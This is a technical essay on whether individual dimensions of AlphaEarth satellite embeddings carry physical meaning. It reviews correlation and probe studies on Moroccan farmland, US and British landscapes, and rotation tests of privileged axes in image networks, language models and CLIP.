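### A different greenness dimension in Morocco

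*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* covers farmland in Morocco, where survey teams recorded the crops and irrigation of 10,383 fields. The researchers compiled monthly satellite data for 2023 to 2025 and reduced each of 34 optical and radar variables to eight summaries, such as the mean, range and timing of the peak. They used these summaries as the external variables for the rank correlations and the probes.

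The dimension most strongly correlated with average NDVI was A49, with a ρ of 0.73 for Landsat data and 0.72 for Sentinel-2. A38 correlated with a vegetation moisture index (−0.72), A30 with shortwave infrared light (0.58 to 0.67), and A25 with a radar signal sensitive to canopy structure (0.71).

The greenness dimension is A48 in the US study and A49 in the Moroccan one, and we should assume that these are different dimensions. If the Moroccan researchers had counted from one, their A49 would be Google's A48, and the mismatch would be another numbering error. However, they give the range as A00 to A63 and write out the whole vector that way. The correlation between A48 and NDVI in the Moroccan data would help settle the matter, but the published results list only the best dimension for each variable, and A48 could be a close second.

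Even a large drop for A48 would not show that its US label was wrong, because the US sample runs from desert to rainforest, while the Moroccan one contains only fields. A dimension that mainly separates forest from desert is of little use for telling fields apart, so another dimension can easily rank above it.

If the land-cover study numbered the dimensions from one, the Moroccan greenness dimension is A50 in that study, a cropland specialist. This match suggests that the label may hold across studies, but eight of the 64 dimensions are in the cropland subset, so a dimension chosen at random would match one time in eight.

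In the Moroccan study, the text gives a ρ of 0.72 and an R² of 0.90 for Sentinel-2 NDVI, but a table gives 0.77 and 0.20. The text is almost certainly right about R². A single dimension with a ρ of 0.77 would normally explain more than half of the variation, so a linear probe that uses all 64 dimensions should not have an R² of only 0.20. The table also appears to be sorted by R², and this row sits between rows with values of 0.91 and 0.89.

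The probes did very well on averages and badly on timing:

| Summary of each variable over time | Median R² |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 |
| 10th percentile | 0.85 |
| 90th percentile | 0.81 |
| Minimum | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.73 |
| Range | 0.63 |
| Timing of the peak | 0.20 |

Linear probes outperformed random forests for 30 of the 32 averages the researchers considered numerically stable. For Landsat NDVI, the whole embedding reached an R² of 0.91. A49, the dimension most strongly correlated with NDVI, had a ρ of 0.73, which would correspond to an R² of about 0.53 if the relation were roughly linear. Much of the information about average greenness therefore seems to be in other dimensions.

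The researchers suggest that a yearly embedding keeps the typical state of a field but loses the timing of its seasons. This is plausible, but their target was also unusually hard to predict. They looked for the peak across all 36 months, so two fields that are greenest every March could have peaks two years apart because one was slightly greener in 2023 and the other in 2025. A vector that summarises one year can't be expected to predict that difference. The month of the peak within that year would be a fairer target.

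A boosted-tree model for classifying fields relied most on A56, A54 and A52 to identify crops, and on A13, A47 and A35 to identify irrigation systems. None of these is among the four strong correlates above. The researchers ranked the dimensions both by how much each improved the trees' splits and by how much it contributed to individual predictions. The two rankings were similar, but both describe the same fitted model, so a different model could have relied on other dimensions.

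None of the top three crop dimensions is in the land-cover study's cropland subset, whether that study numbered its dimensions from zero or one. If it started from one, all three are labeled moss and lichen. The tasks differ, since crop mapping has to distinguish an orchard from a wheat field, while the land-cover task only has to distinguish farmland from everything else. But someone who chose dimensions for Moroccan crop mapping from the published cropland list would have left out all three.

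The Moroccan researchers reject the idea that each dimension has a one-to-one physical meaning, and the probe results support this cautious view. Their conclusion is less careful, referring to "specific dimensions strongly encoding" infrared light, moisture, vegetation and radar structure.

### Which side of the wood

A label can also miss what a dimension does because it compares each pixel only with the land cover at the same pixel. Van der Plas and colleagues avoided this by borrowing a method from neuroscience. They took 100 squares of British countryside, each 1.28 km wide, with maps of elevation and nine land-cover classes. For each dimension, they averaged the land cover in a window of 21 × 21 pixels around every pixel, weighting each window by the dimension's value at its centre:

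$$T(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} e(p)\,h(p+u)$$

Here e(p) is the dimension's value at pixel p, h is a quantity such as tree cover, and u is a step in some direction. The resulting map, called a tuning surface, shows where the trees tend to be when the dimension is high. An ordinary correlation uses only the centre of the window, where u is zero.

Their feature 47 was positive over water. It was also positive along the northern edges of woods and negative along the southern edges. A simplified strip of land, running from north to south, shows why a pixel-by-pixel correlation would miss this:

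| | Field | Field | North edge | Interior | South edge | Field | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree cover | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dimension | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two edges cancel, so the dimension's correlation with tree cover at the same pixel is exactly zero. The correlation is positive with tree cover one pixel further south and negative with tree cover one pixel further north. Researchers who used only same-pixel correlations could label this dimension "water" and conclude that it had nothing to do with trees.

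Shade might explain both responses. The midday sun is in the south in Britain, so the ground just north of a wood is darker, and water is dark too. Van der Plas and colleagues do not test this, but if it is right, the signs at the two edges should swap in New Zealand, where the midday sun is in the north.

The study that reports feature 47 does not specify whether its numbering starts at zero or one. This doesn't affect the comparison with the land-cover study, because that study labels none of the dimensions from A46 to A49. Its own two water dimensions are A62 and A64.

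Within these squares, a linear model using elevation and the nine land-cover classes explained an average of 46% of the variance across all 64 dimensions. Van der Plas and colleagues call their dataset a proof of concept, and 100 squares from one country can't establish what feature 47 encodes elsewhere. The results do show that a useful label may need to describe a pixel's surroundings.

### What 13 effective dimensions can mean

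The dictionary treats each dimension separately, but in their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues used the same US data to examine how the dimensions relate to one another. They found a participation ratio of 13.3, compared with less than 10 for the British squares. Only 47 of the 2,016 pairs of dimensions in the US data had an absolute correlation above 0.5, from which they infer that most dimensions are not redundant.

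These two results may seem to conflict, but many weak correlations are enough to produce a low participation ratio. If all 64 dimensions had equal variance, it would depend only on the average squared correlation between pairs:

$$D = \frac{64}{1 + 63\,\overline{r^2}}$$

A value of 13.3 requires an average squared correlation of 0.06, which corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.25.

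Neither number shows how redundant the dimensions are. If every pair had a correlation of 0.25, the participation ratio would be about 13, but the other 63 dimensions would predict only about 23% of the variance of any one dimension. If instead 17 independent signals were mixed at random into 64 dimensions, the participation ratio would again be close to 13 and about 70 pairs would have correlations above 0.5, but the other dimensions would predict each one perfectly. The published figures are compatible with something close to either case. Predicting each dimension from the other 63, as the variance inflation factor requires, would distinguish the two cases.

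### Local directions and global ones

Rahman and colleagues then tested whether the embedding varies mainly along the same direction everywhere. The first principal component of the whole US sample explains 17.6% of the variance and consists mainly of moisture and vegetation dimensions, including A48 and A57. They recalculated the principal components at each of 10,000 places, using the 100 nearest samples, and measured the angle θ between the local and national first components. The average |cos θ| was 0.17, where 1 means the two components are parallel and 0 means they are perpendicular.

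Two random directions would not score exactly zero. In 64 dimensions, their expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos\theta| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \cdot 64}} \approx 0.10$$

Rahman and colleagues print this formula but give its value as 0.125. The correct value is 0.10, which they use as the baseline for a later experiment. The figure of 0.125 is 1/√64, the root mean square of the cosine, which is always larger than its mean absolute value.

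Local variation can sensibly be compared with the difference between the vectors of two random US places, as well as with random directions. Because the first component, the main national pattern, holds 17.6% of the variance, that difference would have an average |cos θ| of about 0.33 with it. Local variation is therefore less aligned with the national pattern than the difference between two random places would be. This makes sense if the samples cover a small area, where the climate hardly changes but slopes, soils and land use do. A small sample can't be the whole explanation, because the alignment rose only to 0.21 with 2,000 neighbours, which is plenty of data for 64 dimensions.

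Rahman and colleagues trained some ridge-regression probes on samples from the whole country and others on the 100 samples nearest to each of 500 places, then compared the probes' directions for the same variable.

| Variable | Cosine between local and national directions | Resolution of the variable's source data |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 | 4 km |
| Temperature | 0.21 | 4 km for air temperature |
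| EVI | 0.28 | 1 km |
| Elevation | 0.36 | 30 m |

If we take these cosines at face value, the combination of dimensions that indicates more rain in one place has little in common with the combination that indicates it nationally. A single dimension's label would then describe at best a national average. The cosines could be low for at least three reasons, which have different consequences for the labels.

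### Curvature, geography or noise

Rahman and colleagues favour curvature as the explanation. If the vectors lie on a curved surface, the direction towards wetter land varies from point to point on that surface, much as "north" points in different directions in space from London and from Sydney. Some curvature is certain, because every AlphaEarth vector has length 1 and so lies on a sphere.

The sphere itself accounts for very little, however. Near a vector x, other vectors on the sphere differ from x almost entirely at right angles to it. A local probe can therefore miss only the part of the national direction w that points along x, which leaves a cosine of

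$$\sqrt{1-(w\cdot x)^2}$$

The cosine is 0.99 at a typical w·x of 0.125 and still 0.87 at an extreme value of 0.5. The data would have to curve much more sharply within the sphere to produce a cosine of 0.14.

As another argument for curvature, Rahman and colleagues divide an estimated local intrinsic dimension of 10.4 by the participation ratio of 13.3 and take a result below 1 as a sign of a curved surface. But a flat cloud of points gives a ratio of 1 only if its variance is even in all directions. The estimate of intrinsic dimension also depends on the sample. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* reports 7.8 with the same kind of estimator on other data.

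The national probes are also evidence against extreme curvature. A single direction for each variable predicted elevation with an R² of 0.98 and precipitation with 0.84, which would be surprising if the best direction changed almost completely from place to place. This evidence isn't decisive, because large differences between regions dominate a national R², so a probe could distinguish Colorado from Florida very well but still fail within a single Kansas county.

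Google describes the embeddings as suited to vector arithmetic, so moving a vector along the precipitation direction should lead to a wetter place. Rahman and colleagues tested this by moving vectors one local standard deviation along the probes' directions and looking up the nearest real vector. The intended property changed by an average of only 0.007 standard deviations across six variables. This is a poor result for editing embeddings, but it is weak evidence of curvature because the steps were small. Rainfall varies little within most of these neighbourhoods, so a step of one local standard deviation may not be able to change it much.

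The second explanation is that the geography varies, even if the embedding isn't curved. Satellites record plants, soil and snow, and a probe has to infer rainfall from them. The best local clue may be elevation in a mountain range and the greenness of the grass on the plains. The two local probes would then use different dimensions, even though each dimension behaves the same way in both places. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and note that, under either explanation, retrieving real embeddings would be more reliable than constructing new ones.

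The third explanation is that the local directions are mostly noise. Each local probe estimates 64 weights from 100 samples. Precipitation cells are about 4 km wide and the samples are about 2.75 km apart, so about two neighbouring samples share each rainfall value, leaving perhaps 50 distinct values for 64 weights. The cosines in the table also rise as the source data become finer, as we would expect if coarse data made the local directions noisier. With only four variables, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

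The local probes' high accuracy does not rule out noise. Their median R² for precipitation was 0.93, but 64 unpenalised weights fitted to 100 samples of pure noise would reach about 0.65 on those same samples. Even on new samples, a probe can predict well with a poorly determined direction. To see how, suppose that one true direction holds everywhere and accounts for a share R² of the local variation. If the p dimensions are independent and equally variable, ordinary least squares on n samples recovers the direction with a cosine of roughly

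$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{p}{n-p-2}\cdot\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}}}$$

For 100 samples and 64 dimensions, this is 0.91 when R² is 0.9 and 0.34 when R² is 0.2. Noise would then be a minor problem for a variable that is easy to predict.

But local variation differs between directions. The average local participation ratio was 10, so suppose ten directions have a variance of 1, the other 54 have a variance of 0.001, and the true direction gives equal weight to all 64. With R² still at 0.9, the expected cosine falls to about 0.19. The samples barely vary in the 54 weak directions, so the probe can't estimate those weights, and errors in them hardly affect its predictions.

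Ridge regression reduces this noise by shrinking the uncertain weights towards zero. If it removed the 54 weak directions entirely, the cosine would be √(10/64), or about 0.40, because the local probe would recover only the part of the true direction that lies in the other ten. So a single nationwide rainfall direction could produce local cosines of 0.2 to 0.4, close to the published range. The variances in this example are invented, and the real ones surely decline more gradually. Still, the low cosines alone are not good evidence that the relation between the embedding and rainfall changes from place to place.

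### Splitting each neighbourhood in half

A split-half check would measure the noise. The analyst would collect 200 samples around each place instead of 100, divide them into two halves, train a probe on each and calculate the cosine between the two directions. Both halves describe the same place, so any random disagreement between them is estimation error. If the errors are independent, the local-to-national cosine without noise is approximately

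$$\frac{\text{observed cosine}}{\sqrt{\text{cosine between the halves}}}$$

The observed cosine for precipitation is 0.14. If the two halves agree at 0.9, the corrected value is 0.15, and noise explains almost none of the apparent rotation. If they agree at only 0.04, the corrected value is 0.7, and noise explains most of it. The cosines should keep their signs, because absolute values would average about 0.10 even for unrelated directions. The two halves should not share rainfall cells, because shared cells would give them similar errors and inflate their agreement.

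Even if the two halves agree closely, they could differ from the national probe only because ridge regression discarded the same weak directions in both. The analyst should therefore compare predictions as well as weights, by using the national probe to rank rainfall within each neighbourhood and checking whether the local probe does better on held-out samples. If the two probes do about equally well, the difference between their weights has no practical importance.

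Neither check would easily separate curvature from geography, but a user of the dictionary may not need to, because in both cases a label such as "A57: precipitation" might hold only in some regions. If the cause is noise, the label could still hold everywhere.

The labels can be tested without probes. Rahman compared each dimension's correlations between years, and the same comparison between regions would show whether A57 follows rainfall within the Great Plains and within the Southeast, or only across the country as a whole. There is some reason to expect regional differences, because Rahman and colleagues found that the dimensions contributing most to local variation were A59, A15 and A27 in the Great Plains, but A48, A18 and A11 in the Pacific Northwest.

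## Rotation tests of whether the axes are special

The studies so far looked for meaning along AlphaEarth's 64 coordinate axes. Training might equally well have produced a rotated version of the same embedding, with each dimension a mixture of the current ones. If nothing in the training favoured the current axes, a dimension's label describes an arbitrary result of one training run. Researchers can test this by rotating an embedding at random and checking whether the original dimensions match external variables better than the rotated ones do.

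Axes are called privileged if training or architecture makes them different from other directions. Some embeddings have privileged axes and others probably don't, and the training method gives some indication of which to expect.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

To rotate an embedding, we multiply every vector by the same orthogonal matrix Q, which means a matrix for which QᵀQ is the identity. Lengths and angles stay the same. So does the dot product of any two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates:

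$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q\,v = u\cdot v$$

Many self-supervised models use a loss that depends only on dot products. In contrastive learning, the pull-and-push training behind most text embeddings, a standard loss for a matching pair u and v is

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(u\cdot v/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u\cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over v and the non-matching vectors, and τ is a scaling constant. Rotating all the vectors together changes none of these dot products. If one embedding minimises the loss, every rotated copy of it does too, so the loss gives no reason to end up with one set of axes instead of another.

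Rotating the embedding also doesn't change what a linear probe can predict, because we can rotate the probe's weights to match. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves this for models that learn an embedding and a prediction layer together, and concludes that the coordinates are not unique.

A case with two variables shows what this does to labels. Let rainfall r and temperature t be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let an embedding have two dimensions that equal r and t. After a 45-degree turn, the dimensions are

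$$e_1' = \frac{r+t}{\sqrt2}, \qquad e_2' = \frac{t-r}{\sqrt2}$$

A linear probe can still recover rainfall exactly, as (e₁′ − e₂′)/√2. The permutation scores in the table come from the formula for linear probes, 2β²Var(x).

| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of dimension 1 with rainfall and temperature | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Correlation of dimension 2 with rainfall and temperature | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
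| R² of a linear probe for rainfall | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance of dimensions 1 and 2 for rainfall | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

"Rainfall" is a perfect name for dimension 1 before the rotation, but neither dimension has a good name afterwards, even though the embedding holds exactly the same information. An analyst who saw only the rotated version would find two correlations of 0.71 for each dimension and might well publish a label based on whichever was slightly higher.

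Rotating an embedding affects some probes more than others. Ridge regression is unaffected because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation preserves, whereas the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which a rotation changes. A decision tree splits on one dimension at a time, so it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with many small steps. A random forest may therefore lose accuracy after a rotation even though the rotation removes no information, so a rotation test should include a linear probe as a check.

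### Random directions and unit detectors

Two experiments on image networks reached opposite conclusions about whether single units are special. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a given unit and found that they usually had something in common, such as a shape or a type of object. They did the same for random directions, which combine all the units in a layer, and found that those images had just as much in common. They concluded that individual units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

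David Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored units against images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5% and measured how much these overlapped with each labelled concept. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap with its best-matching concept was more than 4% of the two areas combined. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. The full rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and the number fell gradually as they rotated the units in smaller steps towards it.

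Both results can be right because the two groups measured different things. If 256 units each responded to a different kind of object, all equally strongly, a random direction would give each unit a random weight, and one object would get the largest. The top few images for that direction would all show this object and look as coherent as the top images for a single unit. Images of the objects with the second and third largest weights would appear slightly further down the ranking. The top 0.5% of activations would therefore cover a mixture of objects and overlap poorly with any one of them.

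Szegedy and colleagues also judged coherence by eye and did not count how many directions passed, so they could have missed a moderate advantage for single units. The test by Bau and colleagues is more relevant to dimension labels, because a label should describe a dimension over most of its range, not only at its extremes. But Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that this test can only find concepts in the labelled set, so a rotated unit that responds to something else counts as a failure.

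More recent work tests whether separately trained networks learn the same axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) pairs the units of two image networks and measures how well their responses match. The match was better than chance between networks that differed in random seed, architecture or training data. If the axes were arbitrary, each training run should have produced differently rotated axes.

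### What can make an axis special

In an image classifier like AlexNet, the activation function is an obvious source of privileged axes. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces each negative coordinate with zero. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the length stays 1.41. ReLU's effect therefore depends on the coordinate system, and training can exploit that dependence.

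*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) showed that the activation function can cause the alignment. Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. Bird applied the activation function along a chosen set of directions instead of the coordinate axes. After training, the vectors clustered around the chosen directions, not the coordinate axes. There was no such clustering before training. Bird left out normalisation and regularisation and used plain gradient descent with momentum, so the activation function was the only obvious cause.

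The optimiser can have a similar effect, even when rotating the coordinates leaves the loss unchanged. Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. On its first step, it moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Suppose the loss would fall fastest in the direction (1, 0.1). Adam's first step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, take Adam's first step and rotate back, the step is along (1, 0) instead. Plain gradient descent would move along (1, 0.1) in both cases.

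Penalties and constraints can also make the axes special. A sparsity penalty that sums absolute values is 1 for the vector (1, 0) and 1.41 for the same vector rotated by 45 degrees, so it favors vectors that lie along an axis. Requiring all coordinates to be positive has a similar effect, since most rotations would violate that constraint. Rounding each coordinate to a few levels during training can also make the axes special, because the rounding grid is aligned with them.

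Designers can also assign meanings to the axes directly. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) describes ESD, another satellite embedding, in which each of the 12 channels holds a code for one monthly step. A label such as "March" on one of those channels would come from the design, so it would need no correlation to support it.

Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its mean and variance over a batch, reduced the number of unit detectors. They suggested that batch normalisation helps a network rotate its axes during training. Operations that treat each coordinate separately therefore don't always make the coordinates more interpretable.

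### Outlier dimensions in transformers

The clearest evidence of privileged axes in language models comes from outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Olga Kovaleva and colleagues reported in 2021 that BERT and similar models depend on these dimensions. Disabling the normalisation weights for them, less than 0.0001% of a model's weights, made its predictions much worse.

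Tim Dettmers and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models in 2022. In models with at least 6.7 billion weights, at most seven dimensions held extreme values, up to about 20 times as large as those in the other dimensions. Setting these dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

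Such outliers would almost never appear along arbitrary axes. Suppose a vector with 4,096 dimensions has a value of 60 in one coordinate and values of about 1 elsewhere. A random rotation spreads the 60 over all the coordinates and changes each by roughly 60/√4,096, or 0.94, so the outlier would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

The Adam optimiser seems to be a major cause of privileged axes. In 2023, Nelson Elhage and colleagues examined the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Most operations on this vector are unaffected by rotation. After testing other explanations for its privileged axes, including normalisation, they considered Adam the most likely one. In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus trained small language models with different optimisers and found that Adam produced privileged axes in the residual stream while plain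 gradient descent did not.

The trained model doesn't depend on these axes, however. In 2024, Saleh Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the residual streams of trained language models and adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate. The models computed the same function as before, but the outliers were gone, so the values could be stored with only four bits each. The outliers therefore result from how the models were trained and aren't necessary for the function they compute.

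An outlier dimension also does not necessarily have a simple meaning. The evidence shows that a few coordinates are unusual, but not that each of the other 4,089 has a meaning that could be named.

### Rotating language models and CLIP

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the most direct recent test on self-supervised models. They used 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, and 627 ordinary sentences. To compare two models, they took each unit in one model and found the single axis in the other that correlated with it best on some of the sentences. They measured the correlation of that pair on the remaining sentences. They then rotated one model's axes and repeated the whole procedure.

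The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. This drop was small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs of models. It was about as large between models from different families as between two copies of one model that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers instead searched for the best rotation, the models matched better than with the original axes. They call the axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

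Rotation also weakened the match between model units and data from outside the model. The researchers matched units to brain activity in people reading the same sentences. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Correlations with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, also fell after rotation.

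For anyone labelling dimensions, the 0.25 matters as much as the gap, because random axes achieved more than 90% of the match between models that the original axes did. Most of the correlation between a unit and its best partner therefore comes from the shape of the whole space, and almost any set of axes would give a similar correlation. The study shows that the original axes carry some extra information, but a correlation alone is poor evidence that a particular unit is special.

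Small transformers trained from different random seeds can end up almost fully rotated relative to one another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares five such models. A tool for decomposing one model's internal vectors failed badly on the others, but it accounted for 97.6% to 99.0% of the variation after a single rotation was fitted for each model and layer. The fitted rotations were 9.4 to 10.7 units from no rotation, compared with an average of about 11.3 for random rotations in 64 dimensions. These distances imply an average overlap of 0.11 to 0.31 between each axis and the same-numbered axis in the other model, compared with 0 for random rotations. The five models share the same input vectors, which may explain why some overlap remained.

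In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. They reduced the embeddings to a set of components and tested whether the images were spread evenly in all directions or concentrated along some of them. Photographs from ImageNet were clearly concentrated. Images of random noise showed no significant concentration, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on the two versions of the test.

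This test would give the same result for CLIP and for a randomly rotated copy of CLIP, because it uses the images' scores on the components (the left singular vectors of the data), which don't change when all the embeddings are rotated together. The result therefore isn't evidence that CLIP's own dimensions are meaningful. It does show that the space contains special directions. Zhao and colleagues search for these with a further rotation that makes the scores as sparse as possible, not among the original axes.

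### What contrastive learning can recover

A mathematical result explains how an embedding can capture every hidden factor in its data and still have meaningless axes. Roland Zimmermann, Yash Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, imagine that each image comes from a list of hidden factors z, such as the position and colour of an object. They make four main assumptions:

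- The factors form a point on a sphere, and all points on it are equally likely.
- The process that turns factors into images is smooth and never produces the same image from two different sets of factors.
- The two images in a matching pair have nearby factors. The second point is scattered around the first equally in all directions, with a probability proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where z̃ is the second point and κ sets how tight the scatter is.
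- The embedding has as many dimensions as the sphere of factors, the network is flexible enough, and training reaches the minimum of the contrastive loss with an unlimited number of non-matching examples.

Under these conditions, the embedding of an image with factors z is Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q. A linear probe could recover every factor perfectly, but a single dimension would be a weighted mixture of all the factors, with weights that the loss does not determine.

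The proof also shows that the embedding recovers the individual factors, up to their order, signs and scales, if two assumptions change: the factors fill a suitable bounded region instead of a sphere, and both the scatter within pairs and the loss use a distance that depends on the axes, such as the sum of absolute differences. Rotating the embedding changes that distance, so rotated copies no longer have the same loss.

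Later studies relaxed the assumption that all factors vary equally between the two images. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) showed that if some factors never change within a pair, contrastive learning can separate those factors from the rest, but not from one another. Evgenia Rusak and colleagues (2024) modified the loss to learn a separate weight for each dimension, which breaks the symmetry between factors that vary by different amounts. Two factors that vary by the same amount can still be mixed, because rotating them into each other doesn't change the loss.

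All these results depend on assumptions about the data, and a theorem in the next section shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. Real training also stops before reaching the minimum of the loss and normally uses Adam. These results therefore show which axes minimise the loss, but an optimiser could still reach some of those axes more often than others.

### AlphaEarth's training objectives

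AlphaEarth is not purely contrastive, so we have to check each part of its training separately. Brown and colleagues give the details in their supplement.

The main term is the reconstruction error. Each decoder has two hidden layers of 512 units and starts by multiplying the embedding by a weight matrix. If we rotated the embedding, we could rotate that matrix to match, and every reconstruction would stay the same. During training, the decoders receive a slightly noisy version of each embedding, but the noise depends only on the angle from the original vector, so it has no preferred axes either.

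The term that keeps embeddings stable when input images are missing is half of (1 minus a dot product). The text term uses the standard CLIP loss, which compares embeddings by their dot products. Rotating the embeddings changes neither term, provided that the text embeddings are rotated the same way.

The remaining term, which spreads the embeddings over the sphere, is harder to assess. Brown and colleagues describe comparing each embedding with another one from the same batch and minimising the absolute value of their dot product. (They call this "batch-rotated", but it means shifting the order of the examples and has nothing to do with turning the axes.) On that description, the term is indifferent to rotation. But the printed formula is

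$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} |u_i\cdot u_i'|$$

The text says that i numbers the examples in the batch, but 64 is the number of dimensions, and the batches held 256 sequences. If the code instead multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the absolute values, the result depends heavily on the axes. For example, this sum is 0 for the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but rotating both by 45 degrees raises it to 1, even though they are still perpendicular. Minimising the sum would push different places to use different dimensions, which would encourage interpretable axes. The description and the accompanying diagram both point to the ordinary dot product, so a misprint seems more likely, though checking the training code would settle the question.

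The published embeddings also store each coordinate with 8 bits. The rounding changes a typical value of 0.125 by at most about 0.003. Brown and colleagues added this step after training, so it can't have influenced which axes the model learned.

The remaining possible causes of special axes are Adam, which Brown and colleagues used for training, and any operation inside the encoder that treats its output coordinates separately. The encoder's last step scales the vector to length 1, which favours no axis. AlphaEarth's axes are probably mostly arbitrary, though there may be a slight preference for them like the one de Varda and colleagues found in language models.

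### How well random axes would correlate

Even if AlphaEarth's axes were arbitrary, some dimensions would still correlate well with rainfall. To estimate how well, we assume that a linear probe can recover the variable perfectly, that the embedding's variance is spread equally over D directions and is zero in the others, and that the 64 axes and the direction of the variable are random. The correlation between a dimension and the variable is then the cosine of the angle between two random directions in D dimensions. Its typical size is 1/√D, and its square follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (D − 1)/2. Treating the 64 correlations as independent draws gives a close estimate of the strongest correlation.

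| Directions with equal variance | Typical correlation of one dimension | Best of 64 dimensions | Best of 64, exceeded for one variable in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | about 0.32 | about 0.41 |
| 13 | 0.28 | about 0.66 | about 0.79 |

If the data are normally distributed, Spearman's ρ for the best dimension would be slightly lower, at about 0.31 and 0.64. The second row uses 13 directions because the participation ratio of the US embeddings is 13.3. With fewer directions, 64 random axes cover the space more densely, so one of the axes is likely to point close to any given variable. If a probe recovers a variable with an R² below 1, we multiply the correlation by the square root of R².

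In worldwide data, Benson and colleagues found that the first 16 principal components hold 70% of AlphaEarth's variance, which is between the 25% they would hold in the first row and the 100% they would hold in the second. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) reports that 32 components hold 98.1% of the variance in data from 12 cities, and that classifiers using only those components did about as well as classifiers using all 64.

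Uneven variance can raise the baseline further. Suppose that a variable coincides with the first principal component, which holds 17.6% of the variance in the US data, and that the other 63 components share the rest equally. The best-placed of 64 random axes has a weight a of about 0.32 on the first component, so its correlation with the variable is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.176\,a^2}{0.176\,a^2 + (1-a^2)\times 0.824/63}} \approx 0.78$$

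That is as high as the correlation between A57 and rainfall, which is tied for the strongest in Rahman's dictionary. Rainfall surely doesn't coincide with the first component, so this calculation is a high-end scenario rather than an estimate. Still, arbitrary axes could produce correlations as high as the best in the dictionary. The A57 correlation shows that the embedding contains information about rainfall, but not that A57 is a natural unit of it.

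### The missing test on AlphaEarth

No published study appears to have compared AlphaEarth's dimensions with randomly rotated ones. Benson and colleagues come closest, because they tested both the original dimensions and the principal components, which are one particular rotation of the embedding. They sorted the classes of 14 land-cover, soil and other maps into 20 groups, such as water, cropland and roads. A dimension counted as aligned with a group if it could distinguish at least one class in the group from other land. This meant that a random pixel from the class had a higher value than a random other pixel at least 65% of the time, or a lower value at least 65% of the time. They ran the same test on three other satellite embeddings.

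| Embedding | Dimensions | Groups per original dimension (median) | Groups per principal component (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 12 | 9 |
| Tessera | 128 | 9 | 4 |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 7 | 2 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 6 | 3 |

In all four embeddings, the original dimensions are less specific than the principal components. We would expect the opposite if each original dimension stood for one concept. But the comparison is not entirely fair, since many of the later components have little variance and may carry little information about any group.

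A second comparison counts how many of 159 map classes can be recognised from at least one single dimension. At the 65% threshold, AlphaEarth's original dimensions cover 147 classes and the principal components cover 143. At a looser threshold of 60%, they cover 151 and 153. The original axes therefore have no clear advantage for recognising a class from a single dimension.

The original dimensions also vary over much longer distances than the components do. The correlation between values at two places falls to about 0.37 at 1,240 km for the median dimension and at 200 to 270 km for the median component. Random mixing would produce this difference, because each mixed dimension would include a share of the few large components that vary from one part of the world to another. This is weak evidence of mixing, since genuine climate dimensions would also vary over long distances.

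Because principal components concentrate variance, they can't stand in for random rotations. The proper test would use the same data as the dictionary:

1. Choose the best dimension for each of the 26 variables in one set of regions, and measure its correlation in the other regions.
2. Draw a random 64 × 64 orthogonal matrix and multiply every embedding by it.
3. Repeat the first step with the rotated dimensions.
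4. Do this for 1,000 rotations, and count how often the rotated dimensions match or beat the original ones.

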